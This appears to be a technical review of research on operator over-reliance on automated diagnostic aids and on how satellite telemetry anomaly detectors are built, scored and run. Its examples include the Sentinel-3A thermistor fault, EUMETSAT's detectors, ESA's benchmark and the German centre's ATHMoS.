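Trust fell sharply after the aid's early error and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Students who had seen the error opened 97% of the necessary readings on average, against 92% for the others, without taking measurably longer. They kept checking more even after their trust had returned, so a team that judged its engineers' vigilance by asking how much they trusted the tool would have missed the difference.

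*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote, is pessimistic about preventing over-reliance through instructions. These results agree, since every student had been told that the aid could fail and some followed its errors anyway. Experiencing an actual error worked much better than the warning, although 2 of 44 students still followed the next error. The two errors were at most a couple of hours apart, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last until an engineer's next real fault.

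### Tired operators checked more carefully

The same laboratory expected sleep loss to make people rely more on the aid. It had 32 engineering students do the task twice, a week apart, once during the day and once between 4 and 8 in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis in the second session, which was the night session for half of the students.

Seven of the 16 students who encountered the aid's error by day followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 who encountered it at night. Sleepy students opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each check. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and compensated for it. The extra checking came with slower responses to the communication icon and a higher reported workload. Students who had used the most highly automated aid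 also had more trouble returning to manual control at night than by day.

In this experiment, incomplete checking explains most of the errors. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had opened about 62% of the readings needed to check it, and the nine who caught it had opened all of them. The same task has also produced errors after complete checks, which made up about 20% of errors in the missed-alarm experiment, 11 of 18 in the first 2012 experiment and 5 of 11 in the second.

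One night without sleep is a poor model of a month of night shifts. The students had to make an extra effort for only one demanding session, and an engineer who is tired every week may not keep doing so.

### The Daphne trials

AFIRA gave no reasons for its diagnosis. Daphne, a virtual assistant developed at Texas A&M University, is closer to the tools that engineers now use. According to Texas A&M Engineering, it monitors a spacecraft's life-support data in real time, flags anomalies, suggests causes and offers procedures for fixing them. Its developers intend it for crews travelling to Mars, who could not wait for advice from Earth.

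In a laboratory trial, 12 graduate students resolved more anomalies in less time with the Daphne assistant than without it, and reported a lower workload. The team then tested Daphne in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews of four engineers, pilots and other professionals live for 45 days. Daphne did not significantly change how quickly these crews resolved anomalies. Daniel Selva, who led the work, partly attributes this to training and experience, since the professionals had more time with the assistant and more anomalies to practise on.

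Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, compared the trust scores of novices in a laboratory with those of 16 people in four HERA missions. The novices averaged 30.7, while the HERA participants averaged 26.0 working alone and 30.6 working as a crew. Each average has a standard error of about 3 points, so the gaps could easily be due to chance, and the scores are weak evidence that experts trust the assistant less.

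In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (2025), Dutta, Josan and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people to a version of the agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone did one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. With explanations, people performed better, understood the situation better, trusted the agent more and were more confident in their own answers. The agent's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust.

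Explanations raised trust, but greater accuracy did not. This seems worrying, because calibrated reliance needs something closer to the reverse. The design makes the result less certain, though. Each person worked both with and without explanations, while the accuracy comparison was between groups of about ten people, where a moderate effect on trust could go unnoticed. The averages also combine cases where the agent was right with cases where it was wrong, and only the cases where it was wrong can reveal over-reliance.

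In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) had each participant diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies in two sessions with the agent Daphne. In one session, Daphne gave basic explanations, which rated the likelihood of a cause in words. In the other, it gave advanced explanations, with numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Both sessions included cases where the agent was fairly certain of its diagnosis and cases where it was not. The researchers measured performance, trust, reliance on the recommendations, satisfaction and confidence.

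Results declined significantly on all of these measures when the diagnosis was uncertain. Trust and reliance should decline in these cases, because an uncertain diagnosis is more likely to be wrong. The advanced explanations improved performance most in the uncertain cases. If Daphne rates a leaking valve at 45% and a broken sensor at 40%, an operator can see from the numbers that a check is worthwhile and which two causes it must distinguish. The word "likely" beside the leaking valve would not show either.

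The advanced version differed from the basic one in two ways, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers from that of the justifications. A team deciding what to add to its own display would want to know each effect, because a justification takes much longer to read than a number.

### Whether explanations reduce over-reliance

An explanation helps a person judge an answer only if convincing explanations accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a diagnosis is right are 9 to 1. If its explanations are convincing 80% of the time whether or not the diagnosis is right, a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 9 to 1. If they are instead convincing for 80% of right diagnoses and only 20% of wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 36 to 1. An unconvincing one lowers them to 9 to 4. Nearly one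 in three diagnoses with unconvincing explanations is then wrong, so these are worth checking.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, from MIT's Institute for Medical Engineering and Science, describes a study in which non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases with different kinds of AI explanation. The non-experts became more accurate, but largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found them more convincing when they were vague or generic. Vague explanations should have carried no weight, because they fit wrong answers as well as right ones.

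Incorrect AI help did not mislead the clinicians. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* also reports that they did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own view, which is a reason to have them commit to their own diagnosis first.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI, which was explained in words, with heat maps over the image, with both, or not at all. Explanations in words led to over-reliance. Combining words with heat maps was most useful, perhaps because readers could compare the two with each other and with the X-ray. Explanations did harm when their quality did not match that of the advice, for example when correct advice came with an explanation full of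 errors.

Adding more explanation does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) tested increasing levels of explanation on 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, and found that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a gain in its title. But better overall performance can come with more over-reliance. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to follow it every time will raise their average score, but they will also follow it whenever it is wrong.

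The findings disagree less when explanations are compared by what they let people do. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to verify. Daphne's likelihoods helped most where the diagnosis was open to doubt. Fluent text that readers cannot check does worst. The students in Berlin had all the evidence they needed but no explanation, and many still followed the wrong diagnosis. A list of supporting readings would therefore help only if engineers read the values.

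### What students and simulators leave untested

Manzey and colleagues consider their engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. They are more worried that the experiments lasted only a few hours, while habits of trust and loss of skill normally develop over months or years. They suspect that the short duration made the loss of manual skill look smaller than it would be in practice.

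The stakes were also unrealistically low. A student who ordered the wrong repair faced more manual control and a light that stayed red, and students were paid for completing the study. Since higher pay for correct answers reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, an engineer responsible for a real satellite might check more carefully than these students did. But that engineer might also check less carefully after seeing the tool be right for two years. It is hard to say which influence is stronger, so the 43% and 20% from the 2012 paper should not serve as estimates for a control room.

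Unlike in satellite operations, every alarm in the Berlin simulation signalled a real fault, and a new one arrived every few minutes. The students never had to ask whether an alarm was false, which is often an engineer's first question. Their readings were also clean and always sufficient to identify the fault, while real telemetry can have gaps or support two explanations about equally well.

In the HERA missions, the most realistic of these experiments, the clear speed advantage that Daphne had given graduate students in the laboratory disappeared among trained professionals. This result concerns the tool's benefit and is not evidence that professionals are immune to its mistakes. To test that, researchers would have to give experienced crews a wrong diagnosis after weeks of correct ones, then ask them what the readings had shown.

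## The Sentinel-3A temperature sensor and the warning a team might have dismissed

A fault on the European satellite Sentinel-3A suggests how a team used to harmless alerts could dismiss a correct warning. Sentinel-3A collects ocean, weather and environmental data for the EU's Copernicus programme. EUMETSAT, which runs Europe's weather satellites, operates it.

*Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, 2025) describes the case (HKTM is housekeeping telemetry). In November 2020 a thermistor, a type of temperature sensor, on the outside of Sentinel-3A began to report wrong values. The team believes it had come loose. Every two months the satellite rotates for a calibration that uses the Moon, and these rotations loosened the thermistor further and made its readings worse. On 16 May 2022, eighteen months after the fault began, the readings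 changed so much that it was obvious in ordinary monitoring.

An outlier detector run on the same readings marks a change from November 2020. Trollope and colleagues think an engineer who saw that output at the time would very likely have ignored it. This is their judgement, not an observed decision, though several of them work in satellite operations.

Other satellites have also shown early signs of faults that fixed limits missed. In 2009 a thermostat on XMM-Newton, a European Space Agency (ESA) space telescope, began to misbehave in mid-May and set off a limit alarm on 13 July. *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014) reports that ESA's detector, when run on the old data, found the change in readings from two months before the alarm. The failing thermostat had kept the temperature in a narrower band than usual, so the readings were further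 inside their limits than when it worked normally. As with Sentinel-3A, the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for.

### How the detector scores an orbit

Sentinel-3A orbits the Earth every 101 minutes. For each orbit and each telemetry channel, EUMETSAT's software calculates the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the readings. The detector puts these four numbers on a common scale and treats them as a point in four-dimensional space. Engineers choose periods of normal operation as training data, which gives the detector a cloud of normal points.

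A new orbit's score depends on its distance from its nearest neighbours in that cloud. Martínez Heras and Donati, whose earlier ESA tool uses the same four numbers, give the distance between two periods X and Y as

d(X, Y) = √[(avg_X − avg_Y)² + (std_X − std_Y)² + (max_X − max_Y)² + (min_X − min_Y)²]

Suppose the mean of a new orbit is 0.3 below that of the closest normal orbit and its standard deviation is 0.4 higher, while the minimum and maximum match. The distance between the two orbits is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If normal orbits usually lie within 0.05 of each other, this is at least ten times the usual distance. A limit alarm would not go off, because the minimum and maximum have not changed.

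EUMETSAT's tool sorts the scores into green, yellow, orange and red, and engineers get a weekly report covering about 100 orbits. The tool flags a channel if more than 30% of its points are yellow, more than 5% are orange, or any are red.

### Why the early detections looked harmless

After the first odd readings, the thermistor's values dropped back into the range engineers had seen before and followed the usual seasonal pattern. Spacecraft temperatures also commonly rise a little over the years. An engineer who knew this would have had a harmless explanation, and most alerts about rare faults are false. Trollope and colleagues think the engineer would have blamed the detections on an oversensitive tool.

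They also consider a second mistake likely. The engineer might have taken the odd winter readings for ordinary ageing and added them to the training data, so that similar values would stop raising alerts. The detector would then have raised no alerts for the comparable readings later in 2021 and in early 2022, and the team would have found the fault on 16 May 2022, the same day as without the tool.

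Algorithm aversion would then have led to omission errors, because the team would have had little reason to look at the thermistor again once the retrained detector raised no alerts.

How much to believe this account is a matter of judgement. People who know how a story ended usually find the early signs obvious. The paper does not describe them that way, which makes it more credible. But the account also supports the paper's case for cutting needless alerts, which is a reason for caution. Someone could test it by showing engineers from other missions the readings up to the end of 2020 and asking what they would do.

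Evidence from other fields makes it plausible that a team would dismiss the warning. According to *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), analysts who watch computer networks for attacks learn to ignore whole classes of alert that harmless local behaviour explains. Studies in hospitals have found that 85% to 99.4% of alarms are invalid, and these false alarms measurably slow the response to real ones. An engineer who has watched temperatures creep upwards for years could learn to ignore temperature warnings, much as the analysts learn to ignore alerts.

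### Novelty, anomaly and "paranoia"

According to ESA's *Novelty Detection*, a short description of the agency's tool, the developers wanted to identify anomalies automatically but "did not reach that far yet". The tool reports novelties, and engineers have to work out which are anomalies.

One instrument on Sentinel-3 has infrared detectors that a cooler keeps below 80 kelvin. When the cooling stops, temperatures shift all over the spacecraft and some heaters respond. Gas escaping from the warming instrument also pushes on the satellite, which changes the speed of the reaction wheels that control its orientation. An outlier detector can correctly flag all of these changes as unusual, but so many alerts can keep engineers from seeing what they need to know, that the cooler has stopped.

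Trollope and colleagues therefore propose a measure they call paranoia, the probability that an expert would consider a flagged point normal:

paranoia = (harmless novelties + false positives) / (harmless novelties + real anomalies + false positives)

A false positive here is a flagged point that does not differ from the training data. Harmless novelties do differ, so they count as correct detections in calculating precision, the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose a tool raises 50 alerts in a month, of which 5 are false positives, 43 are harmless novelties and 2 are real anomalies. Its precision is 45 out of 50, or 90%, which sounds excellent. Its paranoia is 48 out of 50, or 96%, which is closer to the engineer's experience of the month.

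Paranoia also depends on the satellite. *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024) provides labelled events from real missions. One mission had 31 anomalies and 613 rare but normal events, such as planned manoeuvres and resets. A tool that flagged each of these events once and nothing else would have a paranoia of 95%. On another mission, with 118 anomalies and 78 rare normal events, the same tool would score 40%. A team comparing two tools by paranoia has to run them on the same data.

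A more serious weakness is that the measure is scored as if the expert's verdict were correct. If an engineer had dismissed the thermistor detections in November 2020, those detections would have counted as paranoid, and the tool would have got a worse score for detecting a real fault. A team that then tuned the detector to lower its paranoia would have trained it to miss that fault.

### How normal behaviour drifts

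A satellite's normal behaviour also changes over time, so engineers have harmless explanations available for a warning. Trollope and colleagues plot one Sentinel-3 temperature over eight years. It rises and falls with each orbit, with the Earth's daily rotation and with the seasons. The satellite also slowly warms as its reflective surfaces degrade, though the eleven-year solar cycle has recently cooled it again. A detector trained on only the first year or two of data flags many or all of the orbits in the warmer months of later years, and even four years of data do not prevent this.

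Teams usually respond by repeatedly retraining the detector or by leaving such channels out. Leaving them out gives up much of the tool's value. Automatic retraining can absorb a fault into the training data, and manual retraining takes a lot of work and makes engineers less sensitive to detections.

Martínez Heras and Donati expected the problem to shrink as the set of known normal behaviour grew and fewer things looked new. But each addition to the set also widens what the detector accepts. The Sentinel-3A data from 2017 to 2019 contain two almost constant series of outliers with a known cause that no longer applies. Adding them to the training data would have cleared the old alerts, but the detector would have missed the behaviour if it came back.

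Adding false alarms to the training data does not always work, either. *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Fuertes, Picart and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial at the French space agency, CNES, of a detector that drew a boundary around normal behaviour. The detector kept flagging some infrequent operations even after the team had added them to the training data.

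### What a mislabelled fault does to a detector

When faulty orbits are mislabelled as normal and added to a nearest-neighbour detector's training data, later orbits with the same fault have close neighbours in that data and get low anomaly scores. If the score depends on 20 neighbours, the number EUMETSAT used in one of its analyses, a few mislabelled orbits might not be enough to hide a fault. But the satellite completes about 14 orbits a day, so a day and a half of mislabelled readings would supply all 20.

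Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. They trained the detectors on normal readings, then added readings taken during attacks on the plant, labelled as normal. They scored each detector by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of attacks found. Adding attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data cut the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 from 0.848 to about 0.335. A simpler method based on principal components, which summarises the normal data by its main directions of variation, started lower, at 0.813, but lost at most 0.045 in any test.

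That is one dataset, and it isn't from a satellite. The researchers also split most of the data at random, so some of the attack readings they mixed into the training data probably came from moments just before or after those in the test. This would exaggerate the damage for a new kind of fault, but the comparison is fair for a fault that persists, as the thermistor's did, because later readings often resemble earlier ones. *IMPACT* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in time series, describes the same mechanism, in which detectors treat later anomalies as normal if they resemble the mislabelled samples.

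A team can reduce the risk by having someone verify each label change before retraining. The German control centre does this, according to *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025). In the thermistor case, though, a second engineer might have accepted the same harmless explanation.

### Plots and a single score

The EUMETSAT team also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data. It reproduces unfamiliar data less accurately, and the size of the error is the score. The network used the same four numbers per orbit, but engineers initially saw its result as a single score plotted over time. The nearest-neighbour tool came with scatter plots that showed the new orbits in colour on top of the training data in black.

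In one two-week period, the network flagged two orbits of a channel for no visible reason. The engineers had to draw scatter plots to find that the two orbits hardly differed from the training data. In another case, a channel's average dropped to a lower level while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. The nearest-neighbour tool flagged all the orbits with lower averages, and its plots made the reason clear. The network flagged only one of these orbits, and the authors expect that engineers would have dismissed it as a false positive. The authors were not certain why the network missed the others.

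This comparison is better evidence about displays than about algorithms. Trollope and colleagues note that either tool could feed either display, and that they paired each tool with a different display only to avoid duplicating work. One channel looked steady while its score climbed for two weeks. The climb may have been an early sign of ageing, and tracking such changes can help a team decide when to retrain the model.

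Plots might not have stopped a team from dismissing the thermistor warning. The sensor's readings had returned to a familiar range, so a plot of them would have supported the harmless explanation. Readings from nearby sensors and the timing of the jumps would have been more useful. If the satellite's surface had really warmed, nearby sensors should have shown it too, and jumps that followed the two-monthly rotations would have pointed to a mechanical cause.

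The EUMETSAT team already combines channels in this way to find impacts by debris or tiny meteorites. Its tool reports a possible impact only when at least 7 of 13 channels from the satellite's attitude and orbit control system are unusual in the same orbit. It found all five impacts the team had suspected between April 2019 and June 2024, plus nine weaker candidates.

### Remedies and their risks

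EUMETSAT's remedies are meant to reduce harmless detections so that engineers take the remaining ones seriously. One is to give the detector the flight team's schedule of operations. When an instrument goes into standby, for instance, its temperatures stay unusual for some time after it returns to normal mode. The schedule covers the whole recovery period, so the detector can ignore those orbits. However, a real fault that appears only during a planned operation may go unreported.

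Another remedy is to remove predictable change before scoring. A simple correction for ageing cut the outliers in one temperature channel from 5,198, which was every orbit tested, to 461, of which only one was red. The team then fitted a fuller curve:

f(t) = F_ageing · t^(1/a) + F_annual · sin(2πt/λ_annual + δ_annual) + F_solar · sin(2πt/λ_solar + δ_solar) + i

Here t is time, each F sets the size of an effect, a shapes the ageing curve, each λ is the length of a cycle, each δ shifts a cycle in time, and i is the starting value. With training data from 2017 and test data from the first three months of 2024, the correction reduced 1,290 red outliers to one, which the team confirmed as a true detection. The team appears to have fitted the curve to the whole eight-year record, including the test months, so the result does not show that the curve could have predicted 2024 in advance. Correcting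 the data with a fitted curve could also hide a fault that grows as slowly as ageing does.

The engineers added simulated training data for a regulated voltage. The detector had flagged 43 orbits in one week because the readings were lower by 0.25 millivolts, the smallest step the sensor can report, for about 4% of each orbit. An experienced engineer would not worry about this. The team simulated a week of readings with that variation, and adding them to the training data would have left only 4 of the 43 orbits flagged. Simulation has an advantage over adding the flagged orbits because the engineers have to state what variation they consider normal, and a colleague can challenge it.

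Fewer alerts can also mean less sensitivity. The team tried adding a fifth number, the change in the mean since the previous orbit, to catch sudden jumps that stay within the seasonal range. It made the detector significantly more sensitive but also produced more harmless detections, so the team has left it out for now. A loose sensor might show this kind of jump just after a rotation loosens it further.

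Trollope and colleagues demonstrate these remedies on channels other than the thermistor's. They also publish no overall figures for accuracy, precision, sensitivity or paranoia. They had chosen noisy channels with known faults, so the figures would have been unfair to the tools, and they changed the neural network's settings during the trial. Running the detectors on all 46,000 channels would have overloaded the team. These are good reasons, but the paper still doesn't show how often an alert on an ordinary channel is real. An engineer in November 2020 would have needed to know that before deciding whether to look further.

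## How satellite anomaly detectors are tested before and during use

A team can estimate how often a detector's alerts are real before anyone relies on it, usually by running it on old telemetry in which experts have already marked the faults. The result depends on how well the experts marked the faults, which stretches of data the test includes, and how the test scores hits and misses.

### NASA's test data

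Many papers on spacecraft telemetry use data from two NASA missions, the Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite (SMAP) and the Mars rover Curiosity. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues compiled the data for *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018). They read mission staff's incident reports, looked up the telemetry channels each report discussed, and marked by hand when the fault was visible, which gave them 105 anomalies on 82 channels.

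One detector is a neural network that predicts a channel's next value from its recent values and the commands sent to the spacecraft. A large gap between the prediction and the reading suggests an anomaly. A step called pruning then discards gaps that do not stand out clearly from ordinary noise. The published percentages imply that pruning cut false alarms from 93 to 12, but also cut the number of real anomalies found from 89 to 84. With pruning, seven in eight alerts were real.

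Hundman and colleagues warn that this precision is "overly optimistic". They tested only about five days of data around each known anomaly, from the channel where it occurred. Adding healthy days could only have added false alarms. On SMAP the detector raised 10 false alarms in about 430,000 one-minute readings, or roughly 300 days of one channel. The team's pilot system monitored more than 700 SMAP channels, so the same rate would mean more than 20 false alarms a day. The team tuned the pilot more strictly to reduce false alarms, and it caught several confirmed anomalies, but false alarms were still a major obstacle to making it central to the engineers' work.

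Wu and Keogh (2020) criticize the test data in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*. In about half of the NASA examples, the anomaly differs from normal readings by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal suddenly freezes, which one line of code can detect by checking for three equal values in a row. They judge perhaps 10% of the examples to be even mildly challenging. In three of the test series, a single anomaly covers more than half of the data. Many anomalies also occur near the end of a series, so a detector that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

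The labels are unreliable too. One Curiosity channel freezes three times in nearly the same way, but only one of the freezes is labelled an anomaly. A detector that flags all three has a precision of 33%, compared with 100% for one that flags only the labelled freeze. Wu and Keogh acknowledge that the labellers may have known something that explains the difference, but they recommend abandoning the dataset.

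That seems right for comparing algorithms, because a crude detector can score as well as a good one on easy examples. But it does not mean the NASA detector is bad, since operators need to know about a frozen sensor even if it is easy to spot.

### How scoring can make a useless detector look good

Besides precision, most tests report recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector finds. An F-score combines precision P and recall R:

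F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Spacecraft tests often use β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight.

Suppose 1,000 minutes of telemetry contain one 100-minute fault. A detector ignores the telemetry and raises a one-minute alert every 50 minutes. Of its 20 alerts, 2 fall within the fault by chance. If the test counts each minute separately, precision is 10% and recall is 2%.

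Many researchers have instead used a rule called point adjustment, which treats a whole fault as detected if any alert falls within it. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an engineer look. Under this rule, the useless detector has 100 correct minutes and 18 wrong ones, so its precision is 85% and its recall is 100%. It scores this well because a single lucky alert counts as 100 correct minutes, while each false alarm counts as only one wrong minute.

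Another approach counts each unbroken alert as one event, which is correct if it overlaps a fault. This gives a low score to the detector with regular alerts, but a perfect score to a detector that raises one alert lasting all 1,000 minutes. ESA therefore multiplies event precision by the share of fault-free time without alerts, which is zero for the constant alert.

| F0.5 score under each rule | A one-minute alert every 50 minutes | One alert lasting 1,000 minutes |
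|---|---|---|
| Each minute counted separately | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Point adjustment | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Events | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Events with ESA's correction | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Point adjustment also greatly raises the scores of detectors that have some skill. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which it raises the F1 score of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

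Researchers have since proposed replacement scoring rules. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested these rules with detectors that had no skill, on data that included the NASA sets. The main results come from 250 series that Wu and Keogh had collected as a better benchmark. Under any of the new rules, a single random attempt reached 90% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the series. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, that share rose to 98% under a rule that credits alerts close to an anomaly, but stayed at 14% or less under the most resistant rules. A team that reads a supplier's score should therefore ask how many versions the supplier tried before reporting it.

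### ESA's benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues designed ESA's benchmark to avoid the flaws that Wu and Keogh had described. They collected telemetry from three missions but tested detectors on only two, because the third had few anomalies, all trivial, and many gaps in its data. Mission 1 covers 14 years and 58 monitored channels, and Mission 2 covers three and a half years and 47 channels. Each has more than 700 million readings. Detectors train on the first half of a mission and are tested on the second half, so they cannot learn from later data.

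ESA's anomaly reports were too rough to serve as labels because they gave approximate times, named few of the affected channels and often left out familiar events. Spacecraft engineers and machine-learning specialists therefore searched the whole signal, and used existing detectors to find events they had overlooked. The resulting labels are more complete, but an anomaly that both the people and those detectors missed is still labelled as healthy, so a better detector that finds it is scored as having raised a false alarm.

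The scoring compares detectors in order of the engineers' priorities, starting with the corrected F0.5 score for events, which rewards finding anomalies without false alarms. It breaks ties by comparing how well the detectors identify the affected subsystems and channels, then whether they raise a single alert per anomaly, and finally their timing. Kotowski and colleagues put false alarms first because they take a lot of work to investigate and discourage operators from using the system.

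Giving priority to avoiding false alarms can conflict with the cost of missing a fault. Suppose a test contains ten faults. One detector finds nine and raises nine false alarms, which gives an F0.5 score of 0.55. Another finds five with no false alarms and scores 0.83. If a missed fault costs €2 million and reviewing an alert costs €200, the higher-scoring detector leads to a loss of €10 million and the other to about €2 million. The ranking makes sense if false alarms would lead engineers to stop reading alerts, but that depends on the team. Kotowski and colleagues say that users can change β to suit their needs.

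The best results in each test were:

| Test | Best detector | Precision (corrected) | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | NASA's detector, adapted, with pruning | 99.9% | 42% | 0.79 |
| Mission 1, all monitored channels | The same | 5% | 87% | 0.06 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers | 95% | 94% | 0.95 |
| Mission 2, all monitored channels | A rule that flags readings five standard deviations from the mean | 20% | 97% | 0.24 |

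The small and full sets contain different events, so their scores are not strictly comparable. To check, the researchers trained NASA's detector on all channels and tested it on the small sets, and its precision was still much worse. More channels give a detector more chances to be wrong, so a team that tried a tool on six channels and then switched it on for the whole satellite could see its precision fall sharply.

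The 0.95 score on Mission 2 is also less impressive than it looks. The main results count planned events, such as manoeuvres, as things to detect because none of the algorithms could tell them from anomalies. The test half of Mission 2 had only nine real anomalies among many planned events, and no algorithm identified them accurately. A tool that flagged every labelled event on that mission would get a perfect score, even though 95% of its alarms would be for planned events.

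ESA later ran a public competition on Mission 1 that also counted planned events. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that ranked first, scoring 0.931, on the 35% of the hidden test data whose scores entrants could see during the contest. On the other 65%, it scored 0.853 and came third. Another version of the method scored only 0.86 on the first part but 0.90 on the rest. Choosing the version with the best visible score partly rewarded luck, as in Lyu's experiment.

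*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* reports an F0.5 score of 0.78 on all Mission 1 channels for a neural network that models how channels relate to each other. This is not comparable with the 0.06 score because the paper leaves out ESA's correction for long alerts. The paper also reports identical results on the two missions for another of its models, probably by mistake. Traoré and Kaul (2025) of the German Aerospace Center found early on that simple methods did better on the benchmark than more advanced ones.

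### ATHMoS, a detector in daily use

The German Space Operations Center has run its own detector, ATHMoS (the Automated Telemetry Health Monitoring System), on the satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X since 2022. It analyses more than 1,000 telemetry parameters once a day. The centre has too few labelled faults to train a detector on them, as the competition entrants did, so ATHMoS learns what normal telemetry looks like.

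*Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer, 2023) explains why an anomaly detector must raise very few false alarms. Even one per parameter per year comes to about 30 a day across 10,000 parameters. Checking them would take time and reduce engineers' trust in the system. NASA's detector raised about 12 false alarms per channel per year in the SMAP test.

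ATHMoS divides each parameter's history into 90-minute windows, about the length of an orbit, with a new window starting every 30 minutes. It summarises each window with statistics, compares it with the most similar windows in its training data, and gives it a score from 0% to 100%. A detection becomes high priority only if three consecutive windows score above 90%. Every half hour of data belongs to three windows, so a substantial disturbance should raise all three scores.

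ATHMoS uses two models. One is trained on the past year of data and updated weekly, and the other on the past month and updated daily. If both rate a window as high priority, so does ATHMoS. If the yearly model does but the monthly model rates it normal, ATHMoS labels the window a trend. This keeps gradual ageing from raising urgent alerts. But ATHMoS could also label a fault that develops over weeks as a trend, and engineers who read only the urgent alerts would miss it. Retraining leaves out high-priority detections, but a fault that never reaches that level can enter the training data, as the Sentinel-3A thermistor fault might have.

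### Where the false alarms came from

Helmsauer and colleagues traced many false alarms to the way the software handled particular kinds of telemetry.

| Telemetry | Cause of false alarms | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Regular signals with little noise, such as position | The smoothing method distorted the data at the edges of the period analysed | A filter that keeps these distortions small and local |
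| Counters | The software smoothed them as if they were temperatures | Measure the jumps between readings and the length of flat stretches |
| Readings that should only rise but fluctuate slightly, such as fuel consumption | Both standard treatments flagged the fluctuations | Use the same measures as for counters, but with percentiles in place of exact extremes |
| On/off flags and other discrete values | 90 minutes is too short to show their normal pattern | Windows of 24 hours (planned) |

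These fixes are better than raising the 90% threshold, which would also have hidden real faults. Each fix removes a specific error, and the team can test whether the detector still finds faults in that kind of telemetry.

### Planting faults and testing changes

Real faults are too rare to test every change on, so the engineers inject artificial ones into the data. Because they know where each fault is, they can see whether ATHMoS finds it and how precisely it marks when the fault occurred. These tests showed that the old smoothing method spread a short fault over a much longer period, all of which an engineer would have had to search. With the new treatment of counters, ATHMoS found injected jumps and changes in slope.

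A perfect result on a few injected faults proves little. If a detector finds all n of them, the highest miss rate m that the test cannot rule out at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

If a detector finds all n injected faults of one kind, and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate for that kind is about 3/n. A detector that finds all 30 injected faults could still miss almost one in ten faults of that kind.

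Testers can also inject only the faults they think of, such as a sudden jump in a reading. Few people would have thought to imitate the unusually steady readings from XMM-Newton's failing thermostat. A team could reduce this problem by copying the shapes of past faults on other satellites.

The centre also runs automated tests on new configurations. Engineers choose settings and upload real or synthetic telemetry, and the system reports how the results compare. One sample report compares four configurations of a real-time version of ATHMoS. The more configurations a team tries, the more likely it is that the best one scored highest by chance, as in the ESA competition. Keeping some telemetry out of these comparisons and testing only the chosen version on it would show how much of its lead was real.

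### Confirming new labels

Engineers can relabel a detection as normal, for example if a manoeuvre caused it. Someone then has to verify the new label by hand. The monthly model learns from it the following night, and the yearly model the next weekend. A few examples are often not enough to change the models, so a rare manoeuvre can keep raising alerts. The team is developing software that will suppress new detections if they are similar enough to relabelled ones.

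This would save work, but it would make the manual check more important, because with the new software one wrong label could hide the next occurrence of a fault. At present, a wrong label has little effect until similar cases accumulate.

Engineers can't yet change a period's label from normal to anomalous in ATHMoS, although the team plans to add this. They can report missed anomalies on an internal wiki, but the labels used directly in retraining can only make ATHMoS raise fewer alerts.

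### Running two versions side by side

Helmsauer and colleagues also plan to run a second copy of ATHMoS on live telemetry. They would install a major update on the copy, compare its detections with the current version's across all parameters, and switch to the updated version if it does better. The old version would remain as a backup.

Suppose the old version of a detector raises 40 alerts in a month and the new one raises 15, including 12 that the old version also raised. Whether the new version is better depends on the 28 alerts it dropped, so engineers have to check whether any of those were real faults. They also have to examine the three new alerts. The comparison would not reveal faults that both versions miss.

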